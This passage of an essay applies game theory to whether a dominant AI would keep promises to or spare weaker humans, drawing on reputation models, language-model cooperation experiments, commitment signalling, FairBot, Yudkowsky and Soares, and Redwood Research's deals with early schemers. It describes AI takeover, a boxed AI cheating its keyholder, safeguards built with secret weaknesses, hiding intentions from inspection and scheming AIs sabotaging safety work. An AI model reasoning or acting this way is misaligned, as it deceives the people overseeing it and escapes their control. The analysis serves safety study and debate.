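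Even if the victim cannot retaliate, other parties may be watching, and some of them may deal with the strong agent later. Economists' standard model of this situation is the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten introduced and named in 1978. A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

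In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it shares the market. The nineteenth rival knows that a price war in his town wouldn't change this, so he enters too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty rivals enter, and the chain gets 40 instead of the 100 it would have had if they had stayed out. Selten accepted this logic but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight the early rivals to frighten off later ones.

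David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 how a slight doubt about the chain's motives changes this result. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 by entering peacefully, loses 0.5 in a price war and gets 0 by staying out, and the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain likes price wars. The last rival stays out only if he has come to believe that this chance is above 50%. An ordinary chain therefore has a reason to fight sometimes in the nineteenth town, because a price war there makes it look warlike. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's belief to exactly 50%. The total chance of a price war in the nineteenth town is then twice the nineteenth rival's belief that the chain is warlike, so he stays out if that belief is above 25%. This threshold halves with each earlier town. With seven towns left it is 0.8%, below the rivals' initial 1%, so the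 first fourteen of the twenty rivals stay out.

An ordinary chain fights to deter rivals in the towns still ahead. Under the same 1% suspicion, it would fight only about once in a hundred times if one rival were left, and never if none were. The chain builds a reputation for harshness, but Kreps and Wilson, with Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used the same method to explain early cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. An agent can therefore have reason to build a reputation for cooperation too.

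Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who faces a succession of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. If the opponents think it possible, however unlikely, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, then a patient enough player gets nearly as much as it would if it could commit.

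An example from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, helps to show why. The long-lived player has the same payoffs as A in the prisoner's dilemma, but each newcomer would rather trust a cooperator than refuse to deal with one:

| | Newcomer trusts | Newcomer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-lived player cooperates** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Long-lived player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

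A newcomer trusts when he thinks cooperation is more likely than not. Suppose newcomers begin with a 1% belief that the long-lived player is committed to cooperating, and the player cooperates every time. Any newcomer who refuses to trust must have put the chance of cooperation at 50% or less, so when his successors see that the player cooperated, their belief that it is committed at least doubles. Six doublings take the belief from 1% to above 50%, so at most six newcomers refuse. The player therefore gets 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others, and its discounted average is at least 2δ⁶. That is 1.88 when δ is 0.99 and 1.06 when δ is 0.9. Once δ falls below about 0.89, the guaranteed average is less than the 1 the player could get by always defecting. If the player discounts only because the line of newcomers might end, a δ of 0.89 means that it expects about nine of them.

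The guarantee applies to whatever reputation is most profitable. In this example, that is a reputation for cooperating, because the newcomers' trust is profitable. The zinc thief gets its highest payoff by taking the zinc whatever anyone thinks of it, so it gains nothing from a reputation for cooperating.

Cripps and colleagues then drop the assumption that newcomers see exactly what the player did. Newcomers now see only a signal, which is good with probability *p* after cooperation and with a lower probability *q* after defection. This lowers the payoff that a patient player can achieve. If everyone knows that the player is not committed, and the signals are clear enough, a patient player's best average payoff in the example is 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*). That is 1.875 when *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, but only 1.25 when *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.3.

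Newcomers' doubt about the player's type can still raise its payoff for a while, but an uncommitted player cannot pass as committed forever. If it were sure to cooperate in some round, newcomers would learn nothing about its type from that round's signal, because a committed player would have cooperated too. It would then have no reason to cooperate, so it must sometimes defect. This makes its signals differ slightly from a committed player's, and newcomers eventually learn which type they are facing. Cripps and colleagues point out that newcomers may therefore care how early they meet the player. They think a reputation could last if something kept renewing the doubt, for instance if the player's type could change from time to time.

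The models of Selten and of Kreps and Wilson assume a fixed number of later opponents that everyone knows are coming, while those of Fudenberg and Levine and of Cripps and colleagues assume an endless series. None of these models was meant for an agent that may never meet anyone again. δ can account for a small chance of another opponent, but the guarantee then shrinks to almost nothing. If each newcomer has only a 5% chance of being followed by another, δ is at most 0.05, and 2δ⁶ is at most about 0.00000003.

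### An agent that may meet nobody

Kindness to the weak might still work as insurance, as mentioned earlier, if the agent could one day meet a peer. The peer might be a neighbouring civilisation with norms about how its neighbours behave, or a stronger agent that inspects its past. A single encounter could be enough if the stakes were high. Suppose the agent can treat the weak parties around it kindly at a total cost of *c*. On self-interested grounds, this is worth doing when

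(chance of a later encounter) × (chance that the record is readable) × (net share of such parties that reward kindness) × (discount) × (benefit) > *c*.

Each factor takes the earlier ones as given, so the second is the chance that the other party could read the record if an encounter took place. The net share is the proportion of possible parties that would reward kindness minus the proportion that would penalize it by the same amount. If 30% would reward it, 10% would penalize it and the rest would not care, the net share is 0.2.

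With a 5% chance of an encounter, a 50% chance that the record is readable, a net share of 0.2, a discount of 0.5 and a benefit of 1,000, the expected return is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 2.5. Kindness that requires giving up 1 is therefore worthwhile. If the net share is 0.05, the return drops to 0.625 and the same kindness is a net loss. The next table shows how far each factor could fall, with the others unchanged, before kindness stopped being worthwhile.

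| Factor | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later encounter | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the record is readable | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Net share that rewards kindness | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Discount | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Benefit | 1,000 | 400 |

The investment would fail if all five values were a fifth lower, even though each margin looks comfortable on its own. The return would then be 0.82. Errors of that size are possible because nobody could estimate any of the values to within a fifth.

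The net share is the hardest factor to estimate, and the only one that can be negative. Some parties might reward kindness to the weak, either because it is evidence of how the agent would treat them if they became weak or because they care about the weak themselves. Others might penalize it because they wanted the resources the agent spent on being kind, or because they saw the weak as competitors. An agent that had no idea which kind was more common would put the net share at zero, and then no encounter, however likely or important, would give it a reason to be kind. The argument therefore needs some evidence that parties that reward kindness are more common than those that penalize it.

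The cost must also include every year the agent spends building its record. An agent that gives up 0.1 a year to be kind for fifty years before it meets anyone has given up 5, twice the expected return in the example, unless it discounts the later costs heavily. A dominant agent also controls most of the evidence about its own past. If it could forge a kind record at a lower cost than being kind, and visitors could not tell the difference, it would have a reason, by the same inequality, to forge the record instead.

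At best, this argument supports kindness that requires little sacrifice. If *c* is what an agent gives up by leaving humans one planet out of a great many, it might be small enough. With the same numbers, the argument gives the agent no reason to sacrifice more than 2.5 for humans, however much they stand to lose.

### One-shot generosity in people

People often help strangers they will never meet again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she does not plan to revisit. Many people also give money away in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with an anonymous stranger who has no say. A meta-analysis cited in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

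Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2011) proposed that such generosity is a by-product of uncertainty about repetition. They simulated the evolution of agents that interacted in pairs, some once and others many times. Each agent had only an imperfect cue about which kind of pair it was in. Selection favoured agents that cooperated even when the cue pointed to a single meeting. An agent that mistakes a one-shot encounter for a repeated one suffers a single loss, whereas an agent that makes the opposite mistake can miss a whole series of profitable exchanges.

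Under the standard payoffs, one of these errors is much worse than the other. Suppose the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, and that a repeated relationship lasts ten rounds. In the repeated relationship, the agent gets 20 by always cooperating and 12 by always defecting. In a one-shot encounter, it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If *x* is the chance that the relationship is repeated, cooperating is better when 8*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above one ninth, so an agent that is 85% sure it will never see its partner again should still cooperate.

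This only partly resembles the case of an agent that gives a small probability to later encounters. In the simulations, the partner who might come back is the same one who receives the kindness now, and can return it or withhold its own cooperation. A dominant AI knows that the humans it deals with cannot do this, however often they meet. It would have to be kind to one party in the hope of a reward from another, so the issues of the readable record and the net share arise again.

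Delton and his colleagues show that a habit of cooperating can persist in encounters where it brings no return, if it was useful in the encounters that shaped it. An AI that learned to cooperate among equals might keep the habit after it no longer had equals. But people evolved this habit partly because they judge their situations poorly. An agent that could reliably tell its situations apart and revise its own habits would lose less by dropping it. Other researchers dispute the explanation and attribute human generosity to cultural norms that spread because groups with such norms did better than other groups. On that account, the expected return to the individual matters less.

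### Cooperation among unequals

*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* observes that models of reciprocity have traditionally treated players as interchangeable. Oliver Hauser, Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak (2019) dropped that assumption in *Social Dilemmas among Unequals*. They studied repeated public goods games, in which players pay into a common pool that grows and is then shared out. Players differed in how much money they had and how much their contributions grew in the pool. In the model, extreme inequality prevented full cooperation. In an experiment, groups did best when the more productive player was also richer, and cooperation soon broke down when the less productive player was richer.

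A small example shows why extreme inequality has this effect. Two players hold 100 units between them, and a pool multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally. If both contribute everything, each receives 80. A player who began with more than 80 would be better off if nobody contributed, so the other player could not persuade him to contribute everything by threatening to stop contributing. He might still contribute part of it. He loses 0.2 on each unit he contributes and gains 0.8 from each unit the poorer player contributes, so he gains from a deal as long as he contributes less than four times what she does. The limit on his cooperation is therefore proportional to what she can offer. If she has 10 units, he may contribute up to 40, but if she has a tenth of a unit, he will contribute less than half a unit.

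Later experiments studied milder inequality. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, pairs contributed about 70% of their money when they were equal, when only their productivity differed, and when the richer player was also more productive, but about 55% when the richer player was less productive. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* used a game that paid out only if total contributions reached a threshold. Unequal wealth hindered players more than unequal productivity did, but it made little difference whether one player had twice or three times as much as the other.

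That last result is a poor guide to how people would deal with an agent a million times stronger, because a player with a third of her partner's money can still cost him a good deal by withholding it. These experiments show that people cope fairly well with inequality when both sides keep some leverage. The arithmetic covers the case where one side has none.

### Language models and the chance of another round

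Several studies of language models in repeated games have also varied the chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from Google and OpenAI in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten programmed strategies. The probability of another round was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, and the models knew which. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play a version of Pedro Dal Bó's earlier experiment with people, with continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Neither group compared its results with the threshold for permanent retaliation, which can be calculated from their payoffs as 0.5 in the first study and 0.54 in the second.

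| Players | Threshold | Continuation probabilities | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.75, 0.25 | 85%, 77%, 2% |
| GPT-4o mini (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.75, 0.25 | 88%, 87%, 96% |
| People (Dal Bó) | 0.54 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 9%, 27%, 38% |
| Six language models (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 33%, 38%, 38% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts and nearly stopped cooperating when the continuation probability fell below the threshold. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, cooperated most when it had the least reason to. After each phase of the tournament, higher-scoring strategies made up more of the population, and in the 75% condition GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of the five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the difference between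 the two models is too large to be due to chance.

The models that Zheng and colleagues tested hardly responded to the probability of another round. They cooperated about twice as often when told that the game would continue with probability 0 as when told that it would last exactly one round (33% against 16%), although the two games are the same. These rates are averages across models that differed widely. With no chance of another round, Claude 3.5 always cooperated and DeepSeek-R1 never did.

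Results from other studies are similarly mixed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models' cooperation depends little on the continuation probability, which strongly affects people. In a trust game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), cooperation was near its highest at a continuation probability of 0.925, and raising the probability to 0.95 helped some models and hurt others. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 made no real difference when models played repeatedly with the same partner. But with the standard payoffs they used, the threshold for sustaining cooperation is 0.5, and all the probabilities they tested were above it, so even a player who followed the theory perfectly might not have responded to the change.

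Their comparison of repetition with reputation is more useful for an agent that expects to meet only strangers. They told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, the recent models nearly always defected. Repeated play with the same partner recovered 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models met a new partner each round and could read that partner's record, they recovered only 32%, or 23% if the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated most with partners who had no record, less with partners who had just cooperated, and least with partners who had just defected. In such a population, a kind record is better than an unkind one but may be worse than no record. An agent that assumed a high net share of parties who reward kindness would have overestimated that share among these models.

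*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the prospect of another round affects cooperation when the record of earlier play stays the same. It gave 21 versions of small open models the same record and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a donation game, where players pay to benefit others, cooperation was 61% in the final round and 64% when another was likely. In a game about restraint in using a common resource, the figures were 44% and 59%. In a public goods game, the prospect of another round made almost no difference. The effect on the common-resource game grew with training, from 6 percentage points in the raw models to 25 in those that had finished training on preferences or rewards. Training may have made these models more sensitive to future consequences in that game, which would make their restraint less dependable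 when there were none.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent without equals. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. When the copies were equals, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool from collapsing in every run. In another version, three "peasants" choose first and a "king" may then take everything left. The share of runs in which the pool survived fell by 77% on average, and by 87% when the king could also lie to the peasants about the pool's size. As king, GPT-4o preserved the pool in all five of its runs, while GPT-5 never did. GPT-4o mini took 96% of what the peasants had left, and its pool lasted about one round.

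Most of these kings hurt themselves as well. A player earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of the dollars left in the pool. A king that empties a full pool gets 40 points once. If everyone left the pool alone, the king would get 30 points in each of the twelve rounds, or 360 in all. So GPT-4o mini's behaviour as king is evidence of short-sightedness, and doesn't show what a competent ruler would do. In the best runs, which are more informative about that, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when they no longer needed the pool to regrow. The peasants also had more leverage than humans would have over a dominant AI, because they could take up to $90 before the king moved.

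Affonso found a similar division in games whose length the players knew. He tested 25 models, most of them in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, where people typically cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself, though he cannot rule out that it fails to reason backwards from the end of the game. The newest models played only one trial in each condition, against programmed opponents.

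If Affonso's preferred reading is right, a disposition like this could protect people from an agent that had nothing to gain from a good reputation. But the next round of training might remove it. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%.

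## Commitments that the other party cannot verify

In his calculation, Gauthier assumed a probability that constrained maximizers recognize each other. In practice, an agent that has committed to cooperate must convince others that it has, and uncommitted agents will try to convince them of the same thing.

### Schelling on promises

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Insisting that $16,000 is his limit doesn't help, because the seller knows it isn't. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept his offer or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and understands it. Otherwise, Schelling says, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility".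 The bet also has to be hard to undo, or the seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel it.

A convincing promise can be hard to make even when both sides want one. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Once free, the prisoner will have no reason to keep quiet, so they may search desperately for a way to make his promise binding and find none. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him. Corporations solve a similar problem through their right to be sued, without which nobody would lend them money. An AI that asks humans to let it grow is in the prisoner's position, except that once it has grown, neither blackmail nor a lawsuit could hurt it.

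Schelling also describes ways to make deals without trust. People can tie payment to something they can observe. For example, a man who buys votes in a secret ballot can pay only if his candidate wins. People can also divide the deal into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, they can pay in instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment at a time. This works as long as cheating isn't much more tempting at any one step than at the others. If the last step would make an AI dominant, the AI could gain more by cheating then than it had gained from all the earlier exchanges.

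### A slightly blurred commitment

Schelling's buyer can show the seller his bet. According to Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, even a slight chance that the other side will misread a commitment eliminates the advantage of making it. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff comes first:

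| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C too, and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower can see the move, the leader can play S. The follower's best reply is then S, and the leader gets 5.

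Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that the leader will play S, she will treat any signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can play C and get 6. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is therefore the one where both play C. There, the follower ignores the signal, and the leader gains nothing by moving first.

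Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomize. In the equilibrium they favour, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower is willing to play either move. If she responds to that signal by playing C about half the time, the leader gains nothing by playing C more often. The commitment to S keeps its value because the leader occasionally breaks it, which gives the follower a reason to heed the signal.

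If the signal is wrong with probability *e*, the leader plays S with probability 1 − *e*, and the follower responds to a signal of C by playing S with probability (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*). This probability cannot be negative, so the signal has to be right at least 75% of the time. As accuracy falls toward 75%, the leader's payoff falls slowly. Below 75%, it drops to what the leader would get without commitment.

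| Accuracy of the signal | Leader plays S | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | always | 5 |
| 99% | 99% of the time | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% of the time | 4.88 |
| 75% | up to 75% of the time | 4.50 |
| 50% to just under 75% | never | 4 |

Bagwell's equilibrium still exists at every level of noise, so the theory allows both outcomes. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game for money. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9. The followers mostly took the signal at face value, and the leaders learned this. Simulated learners may do worse. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several models of learning and evolution and found that all but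 one allowed the outcome without commitment. In typical cases, no commitment was the only long-run outcome, however little noise there was.

The effort needed to observe a commitment can matter as much as the accuracy of the observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, fully rational players end up with the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe it at all. A follower who is sure of the leader's action won't accept that loss to check it, which leaves the leader with no reason to stay committed. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies followers who can give up more of their payoff for a more precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

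So a commitment can survive a fair amount of accidental noise, but deliberate imitation is a bigger threat. Let *p* be the chance that a committed leader shows the signal of commitment, and *q* the chance that an uncommitted one does. If the follower acts on the signal, the leader gets 3 + 2*p* by playing S and 4 + 2*q* by playing C, so commitment is worthwhile only if *p* − *q* is at least 0.5. A signal that is 90% accurate for both kinds of leader has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If an uncommitted leader learns to fake the signal 60% of the time, *q* rises to 0.6 and the difference falls to 0.3. The follower then has no reason to believe any leader, and even an honest leader cannot profit from committing.

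### Programs that read each other

Nobody could fake a signal if each player could read the other's mind completely. In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore imagined players as computer programs that exchange descriptions of themselves before a game. Others then found a program for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that if both players submit this program, neither can do better by submitting another. With the standard payoffs, each gets 2, and a player who switched would get at most 1. He called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

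This kind of cooperation breaks easily. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make the other defect against it. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other forever.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid both problems with a program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

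Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so when two of them meet, mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules out defection. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the theorem to the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If that statement had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, making the statement true. Peano arithmetic can verify this from how the programs work, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

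Two FairBots can cooperate without having identical code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. A version that searches only for proofs up to some fixed length also works, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their improved version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated to make her much sicker, but it was never likely to. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates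 unconditionally, yet nobody thinks she should return the favour by spreading the virus. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict her behaviour and respond to it, or if she cared about viruses as much as about her friends.

Humans who could not read an AI would be in the virus's position, even if the AI could read them perfectly. The AI has a reason to cooperate only if their behaviour depends on what it is going to do, so they have to be able to read it. Barasz and colleagues ask whether highly rational agents would cooperate in one-shot dilemmas and answer "no, not yet", because real agents have no perfectly reliable way to exchange source code and the searches for proofs might take impossibly long.

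### A promise made before dominance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to the young AI that offers humans a share of the future if they let it grow. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that the AI's developer knows a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI. The developer and the AI would both gain from a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the AI might be able to bind itself. But the humans cannot tell an AI that will keep its commitment from one that is lying, or one that is sincere but wrong about what it will want when it is far more intelligent.

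Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing. If a fixed share of the cars for sale were broken, he should buy whenever the chance of getting a working one was above 80%. But the salesmen are cleverer than he is, and when they see that he can't tell the difference, they bring out the broken cars. A salesman may be perfectly honest with mechanics and still do this, so his record with mechanics doesn't show that an ordinary buyer can trust him. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a realistic AI would be like this salesman, and would keep its deals only with parties that could tell whether it intended to.

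The same problem arises when someone has an AI locked in a box. Suppose the AI is a paperclip maximizer that cannot hack or manipulate the person with the key, and he is free to decide whether to release it. He seems to have bargaining power, because the AI gets no paperclips while it stays in the box. He offers to let it out in return for half the universe. He studies its code, does not fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will hand over his half at 50%. That gives him an expected quarter of the universe, which seems better than what he would get from the next AI that somebody else releases, so he opens the box.

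Once released, the AI can see that the keyholder would have opened the box even if it had been planning to cheat, because he was guessing from features that a cheat would share. Paying him would halve its paperclips, and its intention to pay did nothing to get it released. If he instead leaves the box shut because he cannot tell whether the AI would pay, there is no deal either.

A little algebra shows how well humans would have to discriminate. Let *k* be the chance that they release an AI that will keep its promise, and *t* the chance that they release the same AI if it is going to cheat. If it has promised them a share *s* of everything, and values resources in proportion to their amount, being a keeper is the better policy only when *k*(1 − *s*) is greater than *t*, or

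*s* < 1 − *t*/*k*.

Humans can get half the universe only if they are more than twice as likely to release a keeper as they are to release a cheat. The keyholder is equally likely to release either (*k* = *t*), so he cannot secure any share. His 50% guess is not in the formula, so raising it to 90% wouldn't help him.

The AI might offer humans tools for reading its internal workings, or offer to design safeguards for them. But the humans could not know whether the tools worked, and an AI able to build a robust safeguard could also build one with a weakness that only it knew about. It might even leave one part of its mind obscure to humans but readable to a superintelligence, so that it could betray the humans and still make deals with any equals it met.

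Humans who understood minds well enough to verify that an AI would keep a complicated promise might not need the bargain, because they could probably build an AI that treated them well without being promised anything in return. This objection is weaker than the rest of the argument. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and checking a mind might also be easier than designing one, though nobody can yet do either for a superintelligence.

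### Partial legibility

A promise can be worth keeping even if humans can only imperfectly predict whether the AI will keep it. If they would release 40% of AIs that keep their promises (*k*) and 30% of those that cheat (*t*), an AI does better by keeping any promise of less than a quarter of its resources. For a promise of 1%, *k* needs to be only slightly larger than *t*. A single star system has about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, so keeping a promise to give humans one would be worthwhile given even a tiny chance that their decision had depended on the AI's intentions.

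However, *k* and *t* describe how humans would respond to one particular AI if its intentions were different and it did its best to hide them. Humans might approve good AIs more often than bad ones and still be unable to tell what this AI would do. After its release, the AI could study how they had examined it. If they had looked in the wrong place, it could become sure that their decision had not depended on its intentions. To be sure enough to deny them the star, it would need evidence as strong as about 80 coin tosses all landing the same way, which a superintelligence might easily find.

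That evidence comes too late to matter if the AI fixed its policy before it knew how well the humans would examine it, and still follows that policy. It would have considered the average quality of the examination, including cases where the examiners got lucky. An AI that decides afresh after its release would give the humans nothing, even if the examination had been excellent, because it is already free. Partial legibility can therefore secure something for humans only if the AI had truly bound itself before they released it.

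### Paying early AIs

Humans could also make deals with AIs that are still too weak to take over, and ask them for things that humans can check. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 plan from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Developers would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent its interests. In return, the AI would, for example, demonstrate its own misalignment, report security holes or stop sabotaging safety research. The foundation would hold most of the money until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

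An early AI has a motive to accept a deal with humans because its alternatives are poor. It will soon be obsolete, and a later AI that did take over would probably have different goals. The early AI might hope that the later one would reward it for its help, but it cannot agree on terms with that AI in advance, as it can with humans.

Suppose that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. Humans would then have to offer it more than *w*/*c* of what it would win by taking control, where *w* is its probability of winning control if it refuses the deal, and *c* is the probability it gives to receiving what it was promised, including the chance that humans are still in charge when the promise is due. When *w* is 1% and *c* is 50%, an offer of just over 2% is enough. Humans would gain from that deal if the AI's help raised their own chance of keeping control from 60% to 70%, since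 a 70% chance of keeping 98% of the future is worth about as much as a 68.6% chance of keeping all of it. But when *w* is 40%, they would have to offer more than 80%, and once *w* is above *c*, even the whole future is not enough. AIs that would be satisfied with a modest amount would stay open to a deal for longer as *w* rises.

Redwood Research sees human credibility, *c*, as the main obstacle. Its *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are badly placed to judge what people tell them, because humans have so much control over them. Developers already train models on invented facts, so a model has some reason to suspect that an offer is invented too. A record of kept promises would help, and Redwood Research recommends starting with deals that developers can pay out immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people should keep their word to AIs, although they don't expect a superintelligence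 to reciprocate. They object to a trick common in 2024, in which users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer without intending to pay.

A later post, *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, argues that people have underrated how much the AI's own credibility matters too. It sorts what humans might buy from an AI by how soon they could check it. They could confirm evidence of misalignment at once, but might have to wait years to learn whether some kinds of research help were sound. An AI's promise not to attempt a takeover is the hardest to check, because humans could usually judge its sincerity only in retrospect. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, without long-term promises from either.

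It also argues that there may not always be a good deal to make. AI might improve so fast that humans go almost directly from being able to control a model without a deal to having nothing to offer that it would accept. A company also cannot promise resources that belong to the rest of humanity, or to people who don't exist yet.

Under the taxonomy, an AI is eligible for a deal if it behaves better when people offer it one, and if its behaviour depends on whether they seem likely to follow through. It does not need to have preferences. Some readers will still find it odd to bargain with software, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that it is hard to discuss these deals without treating the AI as a creature with preferences.

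### After the AI becomes dominant

If an AI becomes dominant anyway, humans keep whatever they have learned from earlier deals, but they can no longer hold it to any deal still in progress. A dominant AI can take the foundation's money, so the trustees have nothing left to pay it with. The developer's good record gives it no reason to cooperate either, because it no longer needs anyone to keep a promise to it. If the dominant AI is a successor of the one that made the deal, it may never have promised anything. The benefits of early deals therefore have to come beforehand, for example when an AI reports a security hole in time for someone to fix it.

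European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these powers as playing the last round of the game. But they acknowledge that some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. They attribute such behaviour to an evolved human sense of honour.

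An AI trained to talk like an honourable person might acquire a similar disposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals for this reason. They expect the disposition to fail as the AI becomes more intelligent, and compare the mature AI to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four. This is a prediction about how training shapes minds, and the game theory neither supports nor refutes it. If the prediction is wrong, and an AI does come to value keeping its word for its own sake, it would keep its promises even to people who had no way to verify them.

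## Updateless reasoning when no counterpart is present

A dominant AI has no use for a reputation, and once humans have released it, it gains nothing by keeping its promises to them. Updateless decision theory (UDT) might still give it a reason to keep them. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, including that nobody can enforce its promises.

### Counterfactual mugging

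Vladimir Nesov devised the standard test of this idea in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and almost infallible predictor, tells a participant that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails.

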